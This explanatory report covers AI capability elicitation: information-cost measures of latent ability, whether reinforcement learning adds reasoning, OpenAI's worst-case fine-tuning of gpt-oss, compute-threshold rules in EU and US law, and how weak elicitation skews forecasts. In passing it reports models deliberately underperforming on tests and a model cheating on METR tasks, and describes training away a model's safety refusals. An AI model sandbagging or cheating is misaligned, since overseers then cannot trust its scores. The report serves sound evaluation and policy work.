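If a model fails a test and then passes after fine-tuning, the training may have brought out something it could already do or taught it something new. In the password experiments, we know which because the researchers hid the ability themselves. With ordinary models, we usually don't know. The difference affects the risk, because an attacker might unlock an existing ability with one good example but would need more data, and probably more money, to teach the model a new one.

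Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to tell the two apart by measuring how much useful information the model takes from its training examples. The measure, excess description length (EDL), is based on how well the model predicts each correct answer. An answer that the model gave a probability of p costs −log₂(p) bits. An answer with a probability of 50% costs 1 bit, and one with 93% costs about 0.1 bits. Then:

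EDL = total cost of the n training answers − n × average cost of a test answer after training

The cost of each training answer comes from the model's prediction just before it trains on that answer for the first time.

Suppose two models train on the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and end with a loss of 0.1 bits per answer on new questions. One model learns the task from a single example, while the other needs 60. A third model trains on questions with random answers, so there is nothing to learn.

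| Model | Cost of the training answers | 100 × test cost | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability already present | 1 + (99 × 0.1) = 10.9 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Ability taught | 60 + (40 × 0.1) = 64 bits | 10 bits | 54 bits |
| Random answers | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models have the same test results before and after training, so we can't tell from their scores which one had to learn the task, but their EDLs differ by a factor of 60. The third model might memorise all 100 answers, but its EDL is zero because memorising them doesn't help it with new questions.

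A single example can have a large effect if it shows the model which of its existing abilities to use. A model could answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and one worked example makes clear which kind of answer the tester wants.

As the training set grows, EDL per example falls steadily if the model already has the ability. If the model has to learn it, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model may need training on many parts of the task before it can answer new questions.

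Experiments support the distinction. *Bits That Count* tested several model families on tasks including arithmetic, reading and science questions, and found that revealing an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. Donoway and colleagues report that first teaching a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, cut the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one.

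EDL depends on the training method, so an inefficient method can make an existing ability look like a new one. It also counts what the model learns about the answer format, unless the tester scores only the answer itself. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but not yet reinforcement learning, which developers use heavily to train reasoning models.

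Even without training, it can also be hard to tell whether we are revealing an ability or teaching it. Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that a pretrained model with unlimited computation could closely approximate its fine-tuned version if the prompt contained the fine-tuning data. This doesn't show that the model already had the ability, because a prompt with that much data could supply the ability, like the French–English dictionary.

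### Does reinforcement learning extend a model's reach?

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training clearly raises scores, but it might only make a model more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. They used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them, usually within tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts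 per problem.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After training, it solves one of them 60% of the time and never solves the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%, but the share of problems it solves within 256 attempts falls from about 99% to 50%.

With hundreds of attempts, a model might sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. In a set of school word problems, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses don't explain that result, though the team could only check small samples by hand. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is very unlikely to work because a solution has to pass a series of tests.

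The paper concludes that the reinforcement learning methods of the time didn't give models new reasoning abilities. Distillation did seem to, because a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than the original model at every number of attempts tested. This fits how VibeThinker-3B was developed. Its developers trained it on solutions from larger models before they used reinforcement learning.

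*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position in its title, for training that follows a curriculum, typically from easier problems to harder ones. This would plausibly help, since a model gets no reward from a problem it never solves but might start to solve it after mastering easier ones.

Yue's results are good evidence about the models and methods studied, but they don't establish a general limit. The models in the mathematics tests had 7 to 32 billion parameters, and the problems didn't involve long work with tools. When the team had the model make 32 attempts per problem during training instead of 8, the range of problems it could solve grew slightly, though the original model still overtook it. The team leaves open whether much more training would change the outcome, and suggests that letting models interact with an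 environment over many steps might.

Whether a task is within a model's reach also depends on how many attempts we allow. With an astronomical number of attempts, even a program that picked tokens at random would write a correct proof. Success within a few hundred attempts is more meaningful, because it shows what someone could get with enough computing power and a reliable way to recognise the right answer.

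For long tasks, even this can become unrealistic. Suppose a task needs 50 correct steps in a row and training raises the success rate of each step from 50% to 95%. The chance of completing the task rises from about one in 10¹⁵ to about 8%. The original model could do every step, but it would practically never finish. For a safety tester, the trained model has a new ability, even if training taught it no new steps.

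Testers should therefore be careful about using the version of a model from before reinforcement learning to judge the version from after it, or the reverse. The earlier version's failure on a problem is weak evidence of how the later one will do. The earlier version may also be able to solve, in a few hundred attempts, a problem that the later one fails, which matters if the developer has published both.

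### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI used fine-tuning to estimate an upper limit on risk before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger of the two models, with about 120 billion parameters, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

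The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly zero with little effect on general ability. They then trained the model further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, with a browser and command line.

In biology, refusals had hidden much of what the model could do. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about 0% because it refused to answer, so its score was almost no evidence of what it knew. The fine-tuned model scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20% on the same questions. But it still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill.

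The team compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent what people might get by tricking the public version. Fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On tests run by SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1, an open model, with browsing.

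Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but the change was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. Every model scored 0% on five simulated networks unless it received hints. Three other methods, including training on successful solutions from a stronger model, added no more than four points. The team estimated from the trend over repeated attempts that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges at least once.

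Few easy gains were left in cybersecurity because the original model hadn't refused any of the tests, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

This study gives much better evidence than a test of the released model alone, because it removed an obvious obstacle and tried several methods. But it doesn't establish an upper bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple and further pretraining might have added dangerous knowledge. They didn't fine-tune the other open models, which probably made gpt-oss look stronger by comparison. This supports their conclusion that gpt-oss added little to the risk from models already available.

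Later scaffolds have made the model useful for more tasks. AISLE's scanner, for example, found the FreeBSD flaw with both gpt-oss models. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, since finding a flaw in source code is a different task from the hacking challenges. But OpenAI's training data had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and AISLE got its results without changing the weights.

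### What a claim of inability should report

A claim that a model can't do something is credible only if readers can check it against the three premises. It should report at least the following:

- **Effort.** Who ran the tests, how long they spent, and which future users they were standing in for.
- **Budget.** The tokens, attempts and money available for each task, and the cost of any fine-tuning.
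- **Methods.** The prompts, tools, scaffolds and training that the testers used, including whether they removed refusals. If possible, they should also show that the same methods can recover a hidden ability from a locked model.
- **Remaining trend.** Whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, and how fast.
- **Safety margin.** The distance between the best score and the level that would cause concern. Redwood Research notes that elicitation doesn't have to be perfect if this margin is large enough to cover what it missed.

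Suppose a developer will restrict a model if it can score 50% on a test of dangerous skills. The model scores 20% as released, 32% after the testers remove its refusals and fine-tune it, and 35% when they also give it ten times as many tokens. That is still 15 points below the threshold. If each further tenfold increase in tokens adds another 3 points, the model would need five more increases, or 100,000 times the enlarged token budget, to reach 50%. Extra tokens alone are therefore unlikely to close the gap.

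A better elicitation method might raise the model's score by more than the 15-point margin. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 added 25 points in METR's tests. That gain started from a raw pretrained model, so a finished product probably has less room to improve, but even a gain two-thirds as large would use up the whole margin. A developer that keeps the weights private can accept a 15-point margin and test again when methods improve. If it publishes the weights, the margin also has to cover all later methods, and the test results alone can't show how large it needs to be.

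## What happens when laws and safety policies classify models by compute or tier?

A regulator has to choose which AI models to examine before anyone has examined them closely. The laws in this table base that choice on training compute, and in some cases also on the developer's revenue, but none of them uses product tier.

| Rule | Compute test | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | More than 10²³ FLOP (indicative) | None | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
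| EU, systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (presumption) | None | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | None | Transparency report for each new frontier model |
| California, large frontier developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million a year | The above, plus a published safety framework |
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | As in California | Yes, for large developers | Close to California's |

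The EU's AI Act defines general-purpose models by their generality, without a compute threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add the threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that generate language, or that turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech still isn't general-purpose, even though it exceeds the threshold. An unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10²³ FLOP.

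The stricter class is for models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still includes that threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which include parameters, data and compute, but also benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it has access to and its number of users. This is the only part of these laws under which a scaffold could clearly affect a model's class. But someone at the Commission or on the panel has to notice the model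 first, because until the Commission adopts further benchmarks, providers have to notify it only about models that meet a compute test.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the law's definitions.

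New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. It also covered models distilled from those if the distillation cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final version uses California's definition of a covered model instead. Whether a company counts as a large developer now depends on its revenue rather than its spending on compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

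### What counts as training compute

Each law that uses training compute has to define which operations count toward it. For the 10²⁵ presumption, the European Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with exceptions.

| Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
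| Generating private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training behind any existing weights that the developer merges or starts from | Training a teacher model for distillation |
| | Training separate reward models |
| | Experiments that only teach the researchers something |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Providers may use any estimation method they believe is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 10.4 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold.

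The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) has a much shorter definition. It counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer makes to an earlier model. It doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so developers have more room to interpret it.

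### One model and six changes

The dense model from the first section, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, took an estimated 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is well above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP below its threshold for presuming systemic risk. The model would stay below the second threshold even if the estimate were off by 30%. Its training compute is about 6% of what California's definition requires.

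The table shows what happens to its EU total after six possible changes.

| Change | Compute that counts | New total | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer fine-tunes it on 100 billion tokens | 0.04 × 10²⁴ | 6.34 × 10²⁴ | No |
| The developer adds a very large reinforcement learning stage | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10.3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| The developer trains it on 1 trillion private tokens from a teacher ten times its size | 1.82 × 10²⁴ | 8.1 × 10²⁴ | No |
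| Another company fine-tunes it heavily | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 8.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Users give it 20 times as many tokens per task | 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Someone builds a better scaffold | 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

Any of the six could change what the system can do. Post-training, larger token budgets and better scaffolds have all produced large gains in other models, but only the huge reinforcement learning stage puts the example model in the stricter class.

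In the distillation row, the teacher has 700 billion active parameters, so it uses 1.4 × 10¹² operations to generate each token, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ for a trillion tokens. Training the student on those tokens takes another 0.42 × 10²⁴. The teacher itself may have taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, but none of that counts towards the student's total. If the teacher's outputs were publicly accessible, the compute used to generate them wouldn't count either, and the total would be only 6.7 × 10²⁴. New York's original clause on distilled models was aimed at this case.

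Inference compute counts when the developer uses it to generate private training data, but not when the model uses the same amount to answer a customer.

A company that modifies another company's model can take on a provider's duties. The European Commission uses an indicative threshold of one third of the original training compute, here 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the company in the table becomes a provider of a general-purpose model. If it can't find out or estimate the original figure, it must instead use a third of the general-purpose threshold, about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, which is about 63 times lower for the same model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach a third of the original compute. In its worst-case tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI used fine-tuning to remove nearly all the model's refusals, and an attacker who did the same would probably use far less compute than that.

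### Product names in the EU rules

A product name has no effect on these calculations. The Commission treats everything a provider does after the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new version number doesn't by itself make a new model. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights, would presumably count as one model. Fable's extra filters wouldn't keep it out of the stricter class, because the Commission doesn't accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model.

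Smaller tiers are harder to classify. If a developer distils a small model from its flagship, the guidelines don't make clear whether the result is a new model or a later stage of the old one. They mention distillation among the techniques that make a model's boundaries unclear. They exclude the flagship's training compute from the small model's total, which suggests a separate model, but their broad definition of a lifecycle could support the opposite answer.

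### Models on the wrong side of the line

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, made the main case against these rules in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, post-training, tools and extra inference compute can all improve a model while adding little or nothing to its training compute, and small models often overtake larger ones. A compute threshold written into law today could therefore cover the wrong models in a few years.

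DeepSeek R1 is an example of a capable model that a compute test misses. DeepSeek reported that V3, R1's base model, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. R1's later training would have needed twice as much compute as V3's pretraining to reach the threshold. Yet in January 2025, R1 scored close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many mathematics and programming tests.

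Very small models will almost certainly stay below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A dense model with 3 billion parameters, the size of VibeThinker-3B, would have to train on about 560 trillion tokens to reach it. VibeThinker-3B is too narrow to concern regulators much, but the same calculation applies to any specialised model of that size, including one trained for hacking.

The threshold also covers models that are no longer advanced. Epoch AI puts the original GPT-4 at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about six times the figure for V3, yet R1 is much better than GPT-4 at mathematics. Because the EU's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, a model can stop meeting it while remaining above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of those would presumably be well behind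 the leaders.

These examples show that both errors happen, but not how often. To calculate an error rate, we would need a list of models that pose serious risks, and no such list exists. R1's test scores make it a missed model under the EU's wording about advanced capabilities, but they don't show that it was dangerous.

The two errors also call for opposite corrections. If algorithms become more efficient, dangerous models will need less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But a model just above 10²⁵ FLOP will become less exceptional if the best models keep improving, which is a reason to raise it. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes the number as an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology changes and supplemented with benchmarks, but it doesn't specify which of these reasons should take priority.

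### Why regulators use compute anyway

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend using it as a first filter to select models for closer study, with decisions about safeguards based on the results of that study. Compute correlates with capability, and early in development, developers can measure it and outsiders can in principle verify it.

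Regulators can apply a compute threshold before training, when there is no model to test. Developers have to reserve chips months ahead, so they can estimate the total compute in advance. The European Commission expects them to make that estimate before the large pretraining run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to cross the threshold. A regulator that waited for benchmark scores would learn about the model much later.

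Compute is also harder to disguise than a test score. A developer can lower a score by putting little effort into elicitation, but it can't easily hide the electricity and chips for a large training run. Someone still has to check the records. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from November in which civil society groups and researchers point out that the EU's most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results.

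How well the defence works depends on what happens to a model after the filter catches it. In California, meeting the compute test alone leads mainly to disclosure, so catching a model needlessly places a fairly small burden on its developer. The EU presumption goes further, and for the provider of an ageing model the threshold works more like a rule with an appeal than a filter. A provider can use benchmark results or forecasts to argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission agrees, the duties end from that point.

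The defence against missed models depends on designation, which is still largely untested. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, and it can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient. The scientists who can alert it to risky models took up their posts only in June. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that in late November they were still deciding the scope of their first work on evaluations.

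Hooker presents strong evidence against using compute as a measure of risk, and Heim and Koessler mostly agree with her on that. They disagree with her about whether compute is worth using as a rough filter. It seems to be, because there is usually no other information at that stage. But the case for the filter weakens over time, because it measures only training compute, and inference compute and scaffolds improve a system after that measurement.

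### Rules based on tested ability

Providers must test models in the EU's stricter class. Most large developers do this under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary code for showing compliance with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires testers to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods to avoid underestimating the model and to reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. Examples include fine-tuning the model and changing its inference compute, scaffold and tools.

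The Code also requires testers' elicitation to match both what realistic attackers could manage and the expected conditions of use, including equivalent scaffolds and tools. These standards correspond closely to two of the premises behind a claim of inability, that the testers tried as hard as later users will and that the test resembles the real task. If a model fails a hacking test with one prompt and no command line, but customers will use it as an agent, the test wouldn't meet either standard.

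Developers' own frameworks base their final decisions on a model's abilities rather than its compute. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set two levels, "High" and "Critical", for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reached "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have also tied stronger safeguards to abilities, such as giving someone with basic scientific training serious help towards a biological weapon.

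This is much closer to what regulators care about. A 3-billion-parameter model would reach the level if it could give such help, and an old, expensive model would not reach it without that ability. The weakness is that the developer chooses the tests, runs many of them and decides when the elicitation has been good enough. If a company will have to restrict a model that scores 50%, its testers have little commercial reason to look for a scaffold that raises the score from 45% to 55%. The EU's rules at least let an outside body ask for the evidence, which the company frameworks on their own do not.

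Tests also take time and money, although tokens are often a small part of the cost. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, running 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost around $3,550. Fine-tuning and skilled staff cost far more, especially if testers want to match the well-funded attacker OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

### What triggers a new test

Suppose a developer releases a new scaffold that raises a model's success rate on a hacking test from 20% to 40% without changing the model's weights. A rule based only on training compute would impose no new obligations, because no training has taken place. Whether anyone has to test the model again depends on which other rules apply.

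If the model is already in the EU's stricter class, the provider has to assess its risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Under the Code of Practice, the provider must update its report on the model when it has reason to think its earlier case for safety no longer holds. The Code's examples include further post-training, new tools and more inference compute, so the new scaffold would very likely qualify. Providers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. This should catch gradual improvements that never look large enough on their own to prompt an update.

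California's trigger for a new report is less definite. According to ZwillGen, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of one. Large developers largely decide what that phrase means, because the law has them explain in their own safety frameworks how they determine that a modification is substantial. One developer could include scaffolds, while another could count only changes to the weights.

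Company frameworks have used several triggers:

- **Effective compute.** Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model was at least four times ahead in effective compute, which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. Google DeepMind's first framework, also from 2024, aimed to test after every sixfold increase.
- **Elapsed progress.** Anthropic's policy also required a new assessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements. Google DeepMind aimed for every three months of fine-tuning progress.
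- **Changed conditions.** OpenAI's 2025 framework covered significant changes in how it deployed an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if they made the earlier reports out of date. It also covered distilled models with an unexpectedly large increase in ability.

The fourfold trigger looks less cautious when compared with the gains from elicitation, which AISI cites as equivalent to five to twenty times as much training compute. A good new scaffold could reach the trigger by itself if the developer counted those gains as effective compute. If the developer counted only training, the scaffold would not count toward the trigger, and only the six-month limit would apply.

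None of these triggers works well when an outsider builds the scaffold. AISLE got both gpt-oss models to find the FreeBSD flaw without changing their weights. Someone who does this uses no training compute, so they can't reach the EU's one-third threshold for modifiers. They also haven't signed any developer's framework. If the original model is below 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider has no systemic-risk duty to reassess it. If the model is above that threshold, the provider must take new uses into account but can't withdraw weights already downloaded.

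### Replacing or adding to the compute test

Hooker suggests combining several measures into an index of risk. The result depends on how the measures combine. Suppose there are 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A compute test catches 7 of the 10 and 20 of the 90 harmless ones, and a benchmark test catches 8 and 15. If the tests make their mistakes independently, we would expect:

| Rule | Dangerous models caught (of 10) | Harmless models caught (of 90) |
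|---|---|---|
| Compute test only | 7 | 20 |
| Benchmark test only | 8 | 15 |
| Either test | 9.4 | 32 |
| Both tests | 5.6 | 3 |

New York originally required both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, a "both" rule that exempts developers that train cheaply. The EU's combination of a presumption and designation is closer to an "either" rule. An "either" rule is better if flagged models face only a short review, because 32 needless reviews do little harm compared with missing a dangerous model. It is harder to defend if every flagged model faces the full set of duties. Real tests also share some of their mistakes, so combining them would help less than in this example.

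A moving compute threshold would deal with ageing models. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year. That would keep the regulator's workload manageable, but the rule would miss more efficient models as the largest runs grew. A developer also couldn't be sure whether the rule covered its model without knowing how much compute its competitors had used.

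Rules that apply to developers don't have to define where one model ends and the next begins. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the whole company once it meets a trigger, such as a level of yearly spending on AI research and development. Such a rule could cover scaffolds, internal models and distilled versions together. California's revenue test does only part of this, because it applies only to developers that already meet the compute test, which excludes a company whose models are all below 10²⁶ operations. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a young company can build. A laboratory with billions from investors and no product yet could train a frontier model and still count as a small developer. A spending test would cover that laboratory, but it would miss a small team that fine-tuned someone else's open model.

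Repeated testing is the only one of these options that directly measures improvements from scaffolds and inference compute. It can't prevent harm between tests, and it takes more work each time the methods improve, because testers have to learn and apply the new ones. A less demanding version would run a small set of automated tests after every significant change and reserve fine-tuning and expert attacks for models whose scores had moved or were already close to a dangerous level. The small set would need a generous token budget and an up-to-date scaffold to catch the improvements that the compute threshold misses.

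## How do labels and weak elicitation affect forecasts?

A forecast of AI ability usually extends a line through past test results, so it repeats any errors in those results. How much these errors affect the forecast's accuracy depends mainly on whether they stay the same size over time.

Suppose the best models' time horizon truly doubles every 4 months, growing from 3 hours to 24 hours in a year. The table shows what forecasters would see with different measurement errors. The last column shows how long after the end of that year they would expect the horizon to reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

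| Measurement | Start of year | End of year | Apparent doubling time | Expected wait for 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 hours | 24 hours | 4 months | 11 months |
| Always half the true value | 1.5 hours | 12 hours | 4 months | 15 months |
| Too low by a factor of 1.5, then 3 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months | 26 months |
| Too low by a factor of 3, then 1.5 | 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months | 10 months |

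If tests always show half the true horizon, forecasters get the growth rate right but expect every milestone 4 months later than it arrives. If tests understate the horizon by a factor that grows from 1.5 to 3, true growth of 8 times looks like growth of 4 times. Forecasters then expect the 160-hour horizon 15 months too late, and the error is larger for later milestones. In the last row, testers get better at elicitation during the year, which makes progress look faster than it is.

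The understatement can easily grow. A fixed token budget, for example, tends to cut off more of what newer models can do. Testers can also run out of hard tasks. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even its expanded task set as nearly saturated by February.

Product names can distort a trend in the same way. Someone who plotted OpenAI's "Sol" models over time would compare a flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, with later models from a lower tier and underestimate the company's progress.

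### Two forecasts for the same benchmark

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) made separate forecasts for weak and strong elicitation. For the weak forecasts, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. For the strong forecasts, they added scores from public leaderboards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in their scaffold and 62.2% in the best public scaffold.

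| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, weak | Forecast for January 2026, strong | 90% expected, weak | 90% expected, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | January 2028 | March 2026 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | June 2027 | December 2026 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the expected date for a 90% score differs by 22 months between weak and strong elicitation. The two Cybench forecasts are closer together because, according to Pimpale and colleagues, people have put much less work into scaffolds for that benchmark. The gap between forecasts based on weak and strong elicitation therefore depends partly on how popular the benchmark is.

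The strong forecast for SWE-bench Verified was much closer than the weak one. Gringras and Salahshoor use 80.8%, from Claude Opus 4.6, as the highest published score in April 2026. That is about 6 points below the strong forecast for January and 27 points above the weak one, though restricted models may have scored higher. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that both forecasts might be too low because they left out growth in inference compute, but on this evidence the strong one was slightly too high.

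The weak forecast was for scores with a simple scaffold, so a high score with better elicitation doesn't strictly refute it. But Liu and Han later found almost no average difference between a minimal scaffold and Claude Code on the same benchmark. If that is typical of newer models, they probably beat the weak forecast even with simple scaffolds, because its trend was fitted to models that relied more heavily on scaffolding.

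### Older models in academic papers

Policymakers and forecasters also rely on academic papers, which often test models that are well behind the best available. Gringras and Salahshoor measured this lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Different models are tested on different sets of benchmarks, so building such an index requires estimating each benchmark's difficulty as well as each model's capability.

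Epoch AI sets GPT-5 at 150 on its index, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. In the version the audit used, which combined 1,470 scores for about 165 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at 142.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.9. A specialised model can have a low index score and still be very good in its own field, and developers can raise a model's score by training for the benchmarks.

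Gringras and Salahshoor began their audit with 112,303 records and used a language model to pick out 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks. They retrieved the full text of only 4,766, but could calculate a gap for 12,668 because abstracts often name the model. For each paper, they subtracted the best tested model's score from the score of the best model available at the time. The median gap is 10.45 points in the current results, although the audit's abstract still gives 10.85. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so either figure represents eight to nine months of progress.

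The main weakness is the phrase "at the time". Only 18% of the full-text papers said when the tests took place. For the rest, the audit generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. The result is sensitive to that choice:

| Assumed or stated test date | Median gap | Months of progress at 15 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 14.84 | 12 |
| 180 days before publication | 10.45 | 8 |
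| 365 days before publication | 3.83 | 3 |
| Stated in the paper (746 papers only) | 3.52 | 3 |

The first three rows also use the stated date where a paper gives one. The papers with stated dates suggest the usual figure may be much too high, because many researchers may have run their tests about a year before publication, when the best models were weaker. But these papers aren't a random sample. Medical papers, for example, were much more likely than programming papers to state a date. The evidence supports a lag of a few months, perhaps as many as eight or nine, at the time of testing. Readers see a longer lag because the best models keep improving while a paper goes through review.

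Ambiguous labels add to the uncertainty. Many papers report only that they tested "ChatGPT", which has run on several models. The audit counts this label as GPT-3.5 Turbo. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead inferred the model from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

For forecasting, the trend in the gap matters more than its median. The gap grew by about 4 points per publication year, and it grew under every assumption about dates in the audit. If the best score rises by 15 points a year while the gap widens by 4, the scores of models in published papers rise by only about 11. A forecaster who relied on those papers would underestimate the rate of progress by roughly a quarter, as in the third row of the first table.

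These figures don't account for weak settings, so a paper that tests the best available model with reasoning switched off counts as having a gap of zero. Only 21% of the 524 full-text papers that tested a model capable of reasoning reported whether reasoning was on, so nobody can calculate how much weak settings would add to the gap. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested, which makes the problem harder to see.

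One might suspect that papers reporting failures test older models than papers reporting successes. The audit found no clear difference between them.

### How scoring rules move an estimate

Even with the model and scaffold fixed, testers have to decide what counts as a success. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and estimated its time horizon under several rules for counting successes. The time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a person takes, at which a fitted curve puts the model's success rate at 50%.

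| Rule | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, with clear cheating scored as failure | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Cheating scored as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Seven faulty tasks left out | 3 hours 28 minutes |
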